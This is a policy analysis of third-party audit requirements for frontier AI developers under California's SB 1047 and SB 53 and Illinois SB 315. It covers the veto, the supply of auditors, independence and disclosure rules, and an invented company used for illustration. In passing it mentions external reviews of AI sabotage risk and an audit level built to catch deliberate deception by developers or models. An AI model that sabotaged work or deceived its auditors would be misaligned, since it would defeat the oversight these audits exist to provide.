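In OpenAI's letter, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government was better placed to manage risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He warned that states would compete with federal agencies for the few available experts. That competition would have affected the audit too, because California would have needed such experts to write the audit rules and serve on the Board of Frontier Models. Kwon mentioned the board but not its role in approving those rules.

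Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's response that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill." That was a slight exaggeration, because Kwon had objected to giving the Attorney General and the board responsibility for national security matters. But he had not argued that any particular safety duty was a mistake, and OpenAI might have accepted the same audit in a federal law.

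Wiener mainly argued that Congress was unlikely to pass its own law. He told Lofgren that it had not even passed a data privacy law. Gandhi added that Congress could always override California's law later.

The California Chamber of Commerce cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the NIST draft as proof that the federal government was already acting. Wiener had answered that argument at a hearing on 23 April, where he said that an executive order could be "revoked in a heartbeat," according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than four months after the veto.

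At the same hearing, Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce had asked the state to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute finished its work, after which states could consider safety protocols tied to the institute's standards. The August amendments partly met this request by requiring the audit rules to be consistent with the institute's guidance, but they did not make the state wait, and the Chamber still opposed the bill.

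### Liability, size and open models

The opponents' main arguments would have applied with or without an audit provision. They wrote most about liability. The California Chamber of Commerce claimed that the bill would hold a developer responsible for harm from any model that someone else built on the developer's model. It compared this to holding an engine designer responsible for every car that used the engine. Brookings pointed out, in a 27 September article on misrepresentations of the bill, that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law.

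Lofgren feared that large developers would stop publishing their models for others to use and modify if they could be liable for what happened next. The audit clause treated open and closed models alike, and an auditor could have checked either kind of developer's tests and safeguards before release. The audit might have been slightly more awkward for an open developer, because an auditor could have asked how it had taken reasonable care over a model it could no longer recall, but that difficulty came from the duty to take reasonable care.

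The dispute over thresholds was about which developers the bill should cover. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that cheaper and more efficient models could cause critical harms "unchecked" because the bill equated size with risk. If so, auditors would have examined the wrong companies, or at least too few.

Other opponents doubted there was a problem to solve. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, called the harms "entirely theoretical" in a joint letter asking Newsom for a veto, and noted that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. Wiener had answered Lofgren's version of this argument by citing national security experts and the developers' own warnings about biological weapons. People who agreed with NetChoice would have seen little use in an audit, however cheap or well designed.

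Brookings identified four especially important misrepresentations of the bill: that developers would have to prove their models safe, that honest mistakes could lead to prison for perjury, that the shutdown requirement reached copies outside a developer's control, and that the bill directly covered small companies. It was less sure that the shutdown claim was a misrepresentation, because one draft had been ambiguous. None of the four was about audits.

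### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

One accusation did concern audits directly, though it was aimed more at Dan Hendrycks than at the provision. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit whose affiliate, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored the bill. He had also helped found Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses and sells tools to protect them. In July 2024 critics argued that he stood to make money from the bill because developers would need to hire outside firms to comply with it.

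Hendrycks responded that month by announcing he would give up his shares in Gray Swan and continue to advise it without pay. He said he was doing this voluntarily to send a clear signal about his motives, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. This account of the divestment comes from Hendrycks.

The critics had identified a real conflict of interest. Section 22603 required developers to test their models before release, so a company that sold such tests could reasonably have expected more business. Gray Swan's usual work was closer to model evaluation than to compliance auditing, but the July draft did not define independence, so Gray Swan could in principle have tested a developer's model and then audited the developer's compliance with the duty to test it.

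It is much less clear that the audit provision was written for Gray Swan's benefit. The Assembly privacy committee's June amendments added the mandatory audit to the bill, and the committee's analysis does not show whether the sponsors had asked for it. If Hendrycks had wanted a profitable market for auditors, the June certificate would have served him better than the yearly audit that replaced it, because developers could not have released a model without the certificate.

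Giving up the shares removed his most obvious financial interest, but not the interests of Gray Swan's other owners, with whom he continued to work. Financial interests were common on both sides. Andreessen Horowitz said it held stakes in many companies that it expected the bill to harm. Whether a yearly audit was a good idea depends on what the audits would have found and cost, not on either side's financial interests.

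### The veto message

The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, and he vetoed it on 29 September. His message to the Senate gives several related reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security." Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
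- It did not consider whether people would use a model in high-risk settings, for important decisions or with sensitive data. It applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them.
- It was not based on enough evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and regulation needed to keep pace with the technology.

Newsom's veto message does not contain the word "audit". He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models when he summarised the bill, but he did not directly criticise the board or discuss its power over audit rules. He also did not object to the cost of compliance audits, the secrecy of their reports or a shortage of auditors.

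Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, that developers should adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He also rejected the argument that the state had no role in matters of national security. In her statement welcoming the veto, published by the House Science Committee Democrats as *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024), Lofgren repeated that AI safety "should be handled at the federal level." Newsom had written that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence.

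Nothing in Newsom's veto message suggests that the audit requirement caused the veto. Removing it would not have met any of the objections he listed, because the bill would still have applied only to large models and ignored how people used them. Legislators could have rewritten the bill to cover models based on their use or measured abilities and left the audit requirement unchanged.

Two of his reasons could still apply to audits indirectly, though he did not make either connection himself. A clean audit report on a large model might have added to the false sense of security he described, if people took it to mean that AI in general was under control. His demand for better evidence also resembles the complaint that auditors lacked agreed standards.

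A veto message also does not have to include everything that influenced a governor. At a conference on 17 September, Newsom worried publicly about the bill's "chilling effect" on open-source developers, but his veto message does not mention open-source models. He might likewise have had doubts about audits that he left out. His silence on audits shows at most that he did not think the provision was worth listing among his reasons.

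## Were there qualified auditors? The objection and the evidence

Newsom's veto message did not suggest that California lacked people to carry out the audits. Business groups have since made that complaint about AI audits in general, and it may be the most practical objection to the audit provision. From 1 January 2026, every developer of a covered model would have needed an auditor that:

- knew enough about frontier models to judge whether a biological-weapons test or a defence against theft was adequate;
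- could see confidential records, and perhaps the model itself, without leaking them;
- had no strong financial reason to please the developer;
- measured the company against standards that other auditors also used.

Many firms had one or two of these qualifications in 2024, but few if any had all four, partly because having one can make it harder to have another. The people who know the most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access. A big accounting firm can afford to lose one client, but few of its staff can judge whether a test of a model's ability to help make weapons is a good one.

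A shortage of qualified auditors would not have stopped the audits, because developers would have had to hire whoever was available. An auditor who had never seen a biological-weapons test could have confirmed that Larkfield ran one in January without noticing that the questions were too easy. The signed report would then have increased public confidence in the model without good reason.

### Who raised the objection, and when

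None of the eight letters from July and August 2024 argued outright that there were too few qualified auditors. Andreessen Horowitz and Lofgren came closest by complaining about missing standards, and OpenAI by warning that weapons experts were scarce.

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) contains a more careful version of the argument. It appeared on 25 March, about three months before the Assembly first made an outside audit mandatory in SB 1047, so it is not a comment on the audit provision. Anthropic expected the law to eventually require some form of outside testing, but it thought nobody yet knew which standards would work, and that "the way to learn that is to prototype such a regime." It proposed a period of practice runs, sometimes with outside oversight, to find out whether the tests worked and whether a third party could confirm the results.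 It worried that easy but inaccurate tests would achieve nothing, and that accurate tests would favour the richest companies if they were hard to run.

Most of this concerned model evaluation, but Anthropic also wanted third parties to "audit company testing procedures", which is close to what an SB 1047 auditor would have done. The case for practice runs also applies to compliance audits, because someone who has never audited a safety protocol will not know which records to ask for. SB 1047 had no trial period, though its first year might have served as one.

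Opponents of a different bill, AB 1405, stated the objection most bluntly. That bill, introduced in February 2025, would have made AI auditors enrol with the Government Operations Agency before carrying out any audit that state law required. In a letter opposing it, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups (TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent." They said the field lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The letter is easy to misdate because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quoted it at length in a July 2026 analysis of a third bill.

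The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, listed nearly the same three gaps in a statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) quoted for a hearing on 1 July 2025. A week later the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) summarised the opponents' case under the heading "Too Soon?" The opponents predicted that early audits would vary in quality, cost a lot and create a false sense of security. They wanted the state to encourage voluntary assessments first and consider mandates once the field had matured.

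These groups had an interest in avoiding audits, and some of their conduct is hard to reconcile with the objection. They opposed AB 1405, which did not require any company to have an audit. The bill would have banned some conflicts of interest and made auditors publish their procedures, providing a little of the framework that the groups said was missing. They argued that it contained almost no standards, and that its definition of an audit was circular because it referred to audits required by other state laws when there were none. The California Chamber of Commerce also didn't mention auditors in its August 2024 alert against SB 1047, which would have required audits.

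The groups may still have been right about the state of the field. But they were describing auditors for every kind of AI system, including hiring and health care software that thousands of companies use, while SB 1047 needed auditors for only a handful of developers.

### Would a mandate have produced auditors?

In April 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) answered the Business Software Alliance by arguing that many AI audit firms already existed, largely because New York City had started to require audits of hiring software. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, the advocacy group Oakland Privacy argued more generally that when a new market appears, people change what they do to serve it.

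This prediction is reasonable, because a firm has little reason to train people to audit safety protocols if no developer has to buy an audit. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in September 2024, firms would have had 15 months' notice before the requirement began. They would have had longer before the first reports, because a developer could have met the 2026 requirement by hiring an auditor late in the year.

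The committee also cited a KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies in which 91% of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI use. This is weaker evidence because KPMG sells audits and the survey appeared in a publication on AI in financial reporting. Business leaders' support for audits is also not evidence that anyone can audit a frontier developer.

Supporters could also reply that few companies would have needed an auditor. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published a frontier safety framework by May 2025, a generous guess at how many developers SB 1047 might have covered. If each audit had taken eight people four months, the 12 audits would have required 384 person-months, or 32 people working full-time for a year. California could probably have found 32 people, though not all would have been experts in biological weapons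 or model security.

But a small market also attracts fewer firms. At $1 million each, those 12 audits would have brought in $12 million a year, which is very little for an accounting firm with annual revenue in the tens of billions. Homewood and colleagues doubted that the largest accounting firms would want the work, given its small scale and the risk to their reputations.

Another reply is that no single firm needed every skill, because an accounting firm could have hired specialists. Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm that might check whether a developer follows its own safety framework:

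| Kind of firm | Knowledge of frontier AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC, Deloitte) | Low | High | High |
| Model evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | High | Low | Medium |
| AI audit firms, such as BABL AI and Holistic AI | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms, such as NCC Group | Low | Medium | High |
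| Consulting firms, such as McKinsey | Low | Low | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and at least one author worked at METR. They still seem plausible, and they help explain why people could disagree so sharply about whether qualified auditors existed. The accountants knew how to run an audit and the evaluators knew what to look for in a frontier model, but neither group knew both.

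A Big Four firm working with a model evaluator would score high in all three columns. Accounting firms already bring in outside experts for specialised audits, and nothing in SB 1047's audit clause prevented such an arrangement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted guidance from the Institute of Internal Auditors that auditors need a working knowledge of AI but may have to hire technical help for tasks such as deciphering algorithms. Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* recommended that "at least some auditors" have deep machine learning experience, and a mixed team could meet that recommendation.

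Contracts for joint teams take longer to negotiate, and if the audit misses something, each firm can blame the other. SB 1047 would have reduced this blame-shifting by making one lead auditor sign the report, but that person would still have had to rely on specialists whose work they could not fully check.

### Auditors in New York and Europe

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023.

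For the central calculation, the auditor works out what share of applicants the tool selects from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each share by the share for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8, but the law doesn't set a ratio that a tool must reach to pass.

Auditors did appear in New York City. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL AI. But the city had told them what to calculate, and that skill does not transfer easily to frontier models. Homewood and colleagues found that such firms usually work on finished applications instead of the large models underneath, and that they have limited security because their usual clients do not need much. New York's experience therefore supports the claim that a mandate brings in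 auditors, but it does not show that those auditors could handle a duty as vague as reasonable care.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison because it applies to a small number of very large companies and contains many vague duties. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must have technical competence and expertise in risk management. It must not have sold the company related services in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result.

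Established firms such as Ernst & Young and KPMG took the work despite the small number of clients, which weakens the argument that they would have ignored SB 1047. The published audits also contain critical findings, so the auditors did not approve everything they reviewed.

The audits were less reliable where the auditor had to make a difficult judgement or lacked evidence. FTI, for example, lacked the evidence to judge how X handled reports of illegal content. Ernst & Young reached no conclusion on some of Facebook's obligations, but this does not seem to reflect a lack of skill, since the reason it gave was that the European Commission was already investigating Facebook's compliance with them.

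Europe's auditors also had detailed rules to work from, which the Commission adopted in October 2023, before the first audits were finished. California's auditors would have lacked that help, because the state's rules were not due until 2027. An accounting firm would also probably need less time to learn to check how a social network handles complaints than to learn to judge a test of whether an AI model can help someone make nerve agents.

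### What was available in January 2026

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest account of the field at the time SB 1047 audits would have begun. Describing the position in December 2025, they wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, "does not yet exist". This only partly supports the objection, because their definition demands more than SB 1047 would have. It requires rigorous outside checks of a company's safety and security claims, systems and practices, based on deep access to confidential information.

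They divide audits into four levels according to how much confidence an outsider can have in the result:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor mainly relies on | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements and tests of one system | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Several months or more | Evidence the auditor gathers, including internal records, interviews and a sample of repeated tests | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
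| 3 | Several years | Continuous monitoring and access to almost everything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The cost figures are loose estimates. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes this kind of auditing, so the feasibility dates may be optimistic.

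An SB 1047 audit would have been closest to the second level if the auditor took it seriously. The auditor would have had to examine compliance with every duty in section 22603 and assess the company's internal controls, which is hard to do from the company's own statements. On this timetable, such an audit might have become barely feasible during 2026.

The nearest existing examples were reviews by METR, a non-profit that mainly tests models. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, examining the company's methods, test results, safeguards and information about how people were using the models. Brundage and colleagues consider this one of the first audits at level 1. METR also saw an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Before releasing its gpt-oss model, OpenAI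 asked outside reviewers to criticize drafts of its risk assessment.

These reviews went further than ordinary model testing because the reviewers looked at how the company had reasoned about risk, but they were not compliance audits. METR assessed whether Anthropic's argument about one danger was sound, whereas an SB 1047 auditor would have had to check a list of legal duties, many of them about cybersecurity, record-keeping and who in the company could stop a release.

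Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent for outside assessment of a frontier company's internal processes or risk culture. SB 1047 would have required such an assessment, because each audit report had to cover whether senior staff responsible for safety had real authority. Homewood and colleagues reported that by May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they followed their safety frameworks. Such reviews would have given auditors useful experience for SB 1047 audits.

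### Which parts of the objection held

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. The largest group, with more than 100 technical staff, was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that a Californian developer could hardly have hired as a private auditor.

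These numbers look small, but conventional cybersecurity auditors were plentiful, and accountants could have handled much of the paperwork. Brundage and colleagues thought the field could probably cover most frontier developers at the lower levels if it drew on academics and other outside experts. The skill shortage would therefore have made SB 1047 audits slower and shallower, but probably not impossible.

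Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must obtain independent outside evaluations, but only to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. SB 1047 had no such exception. A developer that searched in good faith and found nobody competent would still have violated the audit requirement, although it would have been unlikely to face a penalty.

Outside evaluators in 2025 depended on what developers chose to show them. Most could only send questions to a model and read its answers, as any paying customer can. Even projects with deeper access were usually limited to a few confidential documents, some of the model's written reasoning, versions of the model without safeguards, private assurances from the company and, in one case, a staff interview. Testers often had less than a few weeks, and the company sometimes changed the model during testing.

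SB 1047 would have solved some of this problem itself, which weakens this part of the objection. The bill gave auditors a right to the unredacted material they needed. It did not tie the audit to a release date, so an auditor could have taken months. It left access to the model unclear, but an auditor could have checked from the records alone whether a promised test took place.

Developers had good reason to be careful about which auditors they let in. Homewood and colleagues describe a case in which an Amazon Web Services insider found a misconfiguration during a cloud security compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive banking data held by Capital One. The firms with the strongest security mostly knew the least about frontier AI, which was another reason to use joint teams.

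The objection was much stronger on independence. Brundage and colleagues report that most assessment organisations get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose access to the company's next model. SB 1047 would have required the developer to have an auditor, but the developer could have replaced a harsh one the following year.

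The small number of specialist model evaluators would have made this worse. If one ran Larkfield's biological-weapons test in January, it should not then audit whether Larkfield's testing was adequate, because it would be judging its own work. Each testing contract could therefore have removed one of the best candidates for the audit. In 2026 the state would probably have had no rules in force to stop a developer from hiring its evaluator as its auditor anyway.

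More qualified auditors would not necessarily have made the audits reliable. Financial auditing had no shortage of qualified people when Enron collapsed in 2001. Brundage and colleagues recall that Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep Enron happy. They discuss paying AI auditors through an industry levy or insurers instead, but the evidence on such schemes is limited and they do not recommend one.

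The lack of standards was probably the most serious gap. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing a frontier developer. Assessors differed in their assumptions about attackers, their scoring methods and what they counted as a dangerous ability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that auditors borrow existing methods such as Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which engineers use to set out why a system is safe. That method can show an auditor where the evidence for a claim is missing, but not how much evidence is enough, which an auditor assessing reasonable care would have needed to know.

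The gap mattered less for simple duties, such as publishing the protocol or repeating a promised test. An SB 1047 audit in 2026 could therefore have been useful, and could even have caught Larkfield's missing test, but it would have been unreliable on whether the model was safe enough to release. The objection was right that auditors weren't qualified to do the whole job section 22603 gave them, but they could have done a large part of it.

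The supply of auditors in January 2026 had developed without SB 1047, so firms had no legal deadline to prepare for and no guaranteed clients. If the bill had become law, there would almost certainly have been more auditors by then, though nobody can know how many or how good. A deadline could also have drawn in firms willing to sign weak reports for low fees. Legislators who considered a similar audit requirement for SB 53 in 2025 were more cautious and proposed to start it in 2030.

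### The field in late 2026

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside testers, but that people still questioned both the science and the testers' independence. The expansion should help with the skill shortage, since people who test models can join audit teams, but it does not mean that many firms now have experience of compliance audits.

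Anthropic had also stopped asking for a long trial period. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models should have to pass testing and auditing, as aeroplanes do. The company published a proposed framework at the same time, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in its July analysis. Developers would have six months from the law's enactment to start working with a qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, could question the developer, and would publish its own review.

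Six months is much less than the 15 months SB 1047 would have allowed, so Anthropic evidently thought enough evaluators existed for this job or soon would. But the job is narrower than an SB 1047 audit, because the evaluator mainly reviews the company's account of a few specified risks. Anthropic also asked governments to write standards for evaluators, consider licensing them and help pay for new ones, which suggests it did not think the supply was secure.

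The same committee had been fairly dismissive of the auditor shortage in April 2025, but by July 2026 it thought the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them, what standards to apply and how to keep auditors independent. Another difficulty, which Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, was that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This affects compliance auditors less than testers, because checking whether a promised test was run is as easy for a new model as for an old one. But an auditor who has to decide whether the test was good enough also depends on those evaluation methods.

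Independence may have become harder to establish. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued that safety claims still rested entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies had chosen. This slightly overstates the problem, because the British and American governments also test some models, but it fairly describes the private market. The federation proposed a new body to accredit and fund assessors.

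Critics had also begun to question assessors' politics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophes. Charitable funding can free an evaluator from depending on the companies it assesses, but if the donors are known for fearing AI, a company that receives a bad report can claim the evaluator was biased.

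## The audit provision in later bills and laws

Less than ten months after Newsom's veto, the California legislature was again considering a yearly audit requirement, this time in SB 53, a bill that imposed far fewer duties on developers. Senator Scott Wiener based the bill on a June 2025 report by experts whom Newsom had asked how the state should regulate frontier models. SB 53 required large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, but it contained no duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing dangerous models.

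SB 53 did not require audits at first. The Assembly privacy committee, which had proposed the certificate of compliance in June 2024, added the requirement on 16 July 2025 and approved the bill 9–0, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

### SB 53 gains and loses an audit clause

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) contains the full audit clause. The clause would have required a large developer to hire an independent auditor at least once a year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety plan and listed any part of the plan that was too unclear to check.

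This audit would have been narrower than SB 1047's, because the auditor would not have had to judge whether the developer took reasonable care. The duty to list unclear passages was new, and it would have been relevant to the later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI conceded that its safety framework was ambiguous. An auditor might have pointed out the ambiguity before a release depended on it.

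The clause also required every audit team to include someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in model safety. This was sensible because accountants and model evaluators each had only half the necessary skills.

The public would have learned little from these audits. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary" within 30 days, and the bill exempted that summary from public records requests. The Attorney General would have published anonymised, aggregated information about the audits. The full report would have stayed with the developer, which had to keep it for five years.

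The clause's penalties were stricter than SB 1047's in one respect. A developer that knowingly skipped an audit could have been fined up to $100,000 even if nobody was in danger. An auditor who broke the rules could have been fined up to $10,000.

The committee chose 2030 to give the auditing industry four years to grow. It acknowledged doubts that there were enough auditors, but argued that accountability "should not hinge on a catastrophic safety incident." It also relied on the experts' report, which had called for third-party assessment. But the passages it quoted gave weaker support than it implied, because they praised the thousands of outsiders willing to look for risks in AI models, which is an argument for model evaluation more than for a yearly compliance audit.

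The clause lasted about six weeks. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a news report with a correction dated 5 September 2025, dated its removal to the previous week. This suggests that the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed it in its 29 August amendments, although legislators rewrote much of the bill again on 5 September.

Nobody seems to have given a public reason for the removal. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, lists it first among recent amendments but does not explain it. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes how the Appropriations Committee decides in secret which bills may proceed. Wiener's communications director told the newspaper that the late changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies,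 advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked for the reasons, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." Wiener said on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details.

The shortage of auditors is not a very convincing explanation for why SB 53 lost its audit requirement, because the 2030 start date had already dealt with the shortage. Wiener may have given up the audit to reduce industry opposition or to make Newsom's signature more likely, but there is no direct evidence for either. Other California bills also lost independent audit requirements that were in earlier versions, including SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 503, on AI in health care.

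Anthropic supported SB 53 after the audit requirement was cut. In the part of its letter quoted in the floor analysis, Anthropic welcomed the bill's reliance on disclosure and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, but did not mention audits. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

Transformer concluded that without audits, catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. This was a little too pessimistic, since the Midas Project made its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex from outside OpenAI. But outside groups have no right to the test records and can only compare a company's published promises with its visible conduct.

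In July 2025, the California committee described New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, then awaiting the governor's decision, as requiring independent audits. According to the law firm Cooley, the law as later amended does not require them.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois was the first state to require the audits by law. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the state Senate 52–5 on 21 May 2026 and the House 110–0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July, probably on the 6th, the date given by the law firms Skadden, in Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and Wilson Sonsini (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July.

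Most of the act follows California's SB 53. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which is much the same thing as SB 1047's safety and security protocol. The audit clause is closer to SB 1047, as a comparison with the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows:

| | SB 1047 as passed | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
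| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, if later |
| Who needs an audit | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| What the auditor checks | All of section 22603, including reasonable care | All of Section 10, mainly the company's framework and public reports |
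| Main findings | Steps taken to comply; any violations identified | Whether the company "substantially complied"; material deviations |
| Auditor conflicts | Left to a state agency's rules | No financial interest in either direction; no fee that depends on the result |
| Publication | Redacted report, with no deadline | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| What the state receives | Redacted report; the Attorney General could request the full one | Redacted report only |
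| Maximum fine for skipping an audit, if there is no harm or imminent threat | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Fine for a dishonest auditor | Yes | None |

Some of the wording is nearly identical. Both texts require a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of ...", and both end the list of the report's contents with the lead auditor's signature certifying the results. Both give the auditor access to unredacted material and require the developer to keep the full report for five years after the model is no longer available. The wording may have reached Illinois through other states' bills. The Illinois clause also contains an editing error, since it refers to staff responsible for "such implementation" without mentioning any implementation earlier.

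### Who needs an audit, and against what standard

The revenue test changes who has to pay for an audit. Larkfield, the invented company with a $150 million model, would have needed one under SB 1047 from the start. In Illinois it would need one only after a year in which it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million. The test protects start-ups more directly than SB 1047 did, but a young company with rich investors and few customers could train a very powerful model without an audit. In September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies above the same two thresholds in California's law: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

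The Illinois auditor has an easier task. Section 10 requires the company to describe how it approaches ten subjects, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and protecting unreleased model weights, and then to do what it has described. An auditor can check most of that from records. But Section 10 does not require reasonable care or prohibit unreasonable risk, so a company with a weak framework can pass the audit by following it. Under SB 1047, a weak protocol might itself have been a violation.

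Cooley advises companies that AI audits involve judgements about model safety and about whether precautions work. The Illinois text requires less of the auditor, but the auditor cannot avoid such judgements completely, because Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company publicly claims that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section has to consider whether the claim is true, or at least whether the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

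The Illinois audit also does not directly cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours or the whistleblower protections, because these are in separate sections (15 and 20). SB 1047 put incident reporting in the section that the auditor checked. An Illinois auditor would still look at the company's procedures for incidents, because the framework has to describe them, but might not have to check whether a particular report was on time.

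SB 1047's auditor had to list violations without giving an overall verdict. The Illinois act requires the auditor to state whether the company substantially complied, and then to describe any material deviation and the reason for it. This gives readers a conclusion and should keep trivial lapses from crowding out serious ones. But the act does not define "substantially" or "material", so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same missed test.

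### Independence without a rulebook

Illinois's statute includes several rules that SB 1047 would have left to the Government Operations Agency. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people who know about frontier model safety. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

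These rules would bar an auditor who owns the client's shares. They probably would not stop a firm from testing a company's model in January and auditing that company's testing in June. "Financial interest" must mean something narrower than an ordinary contract, such as shares or a loan, because otherwise the audit contract itself would break the rule. The act also lets a developer use the same auditor every year, and it lets a former employee of the developer take part in the audit as long as the report discloses any conflict.

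The Illinois act does not require any state agency to write detailed rules for the audits. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which is hardly more informative than the phrase in SB 1047. Auditors would have lacked detailed rules for about a year under SB 1047, but may lack them for much longer in Illinois unless the profession or another government writes some.

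Illinois avoided the funding problem in SB 1047, which gave its agency no money. The Illinois act requires large developers to pay the state's emergency management agency a share of the cost of administering it.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job. As in California, it is unclear whether this includes the model itself or interviews with staff. The developer may require confidentiality, limit note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks, which the text of SB 1047 did not address. They could also slow a thorough audit, and an auditor who cannot keep copies may struggle to defend a critical finding later.

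### What the public and the state can read

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency. The developer must also describe and justify its redactions, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. SB 1047 did not set this deadline or require developers to explain their redactions. Under these rules, Larkfield could not have delayed an October report until spring, and readers would have known whether a redacted paragraph contained a trade secret or a security weakness.

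The state, however, has less access than California would have had under SB 1047. The act gives the two agencies the report "with redactions, upon request", so they have no express right to the full version. Summaries of the act tend to omit this. For example, *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later California bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, mentions the agencies' access to audit reports but not that the developer may redact them.

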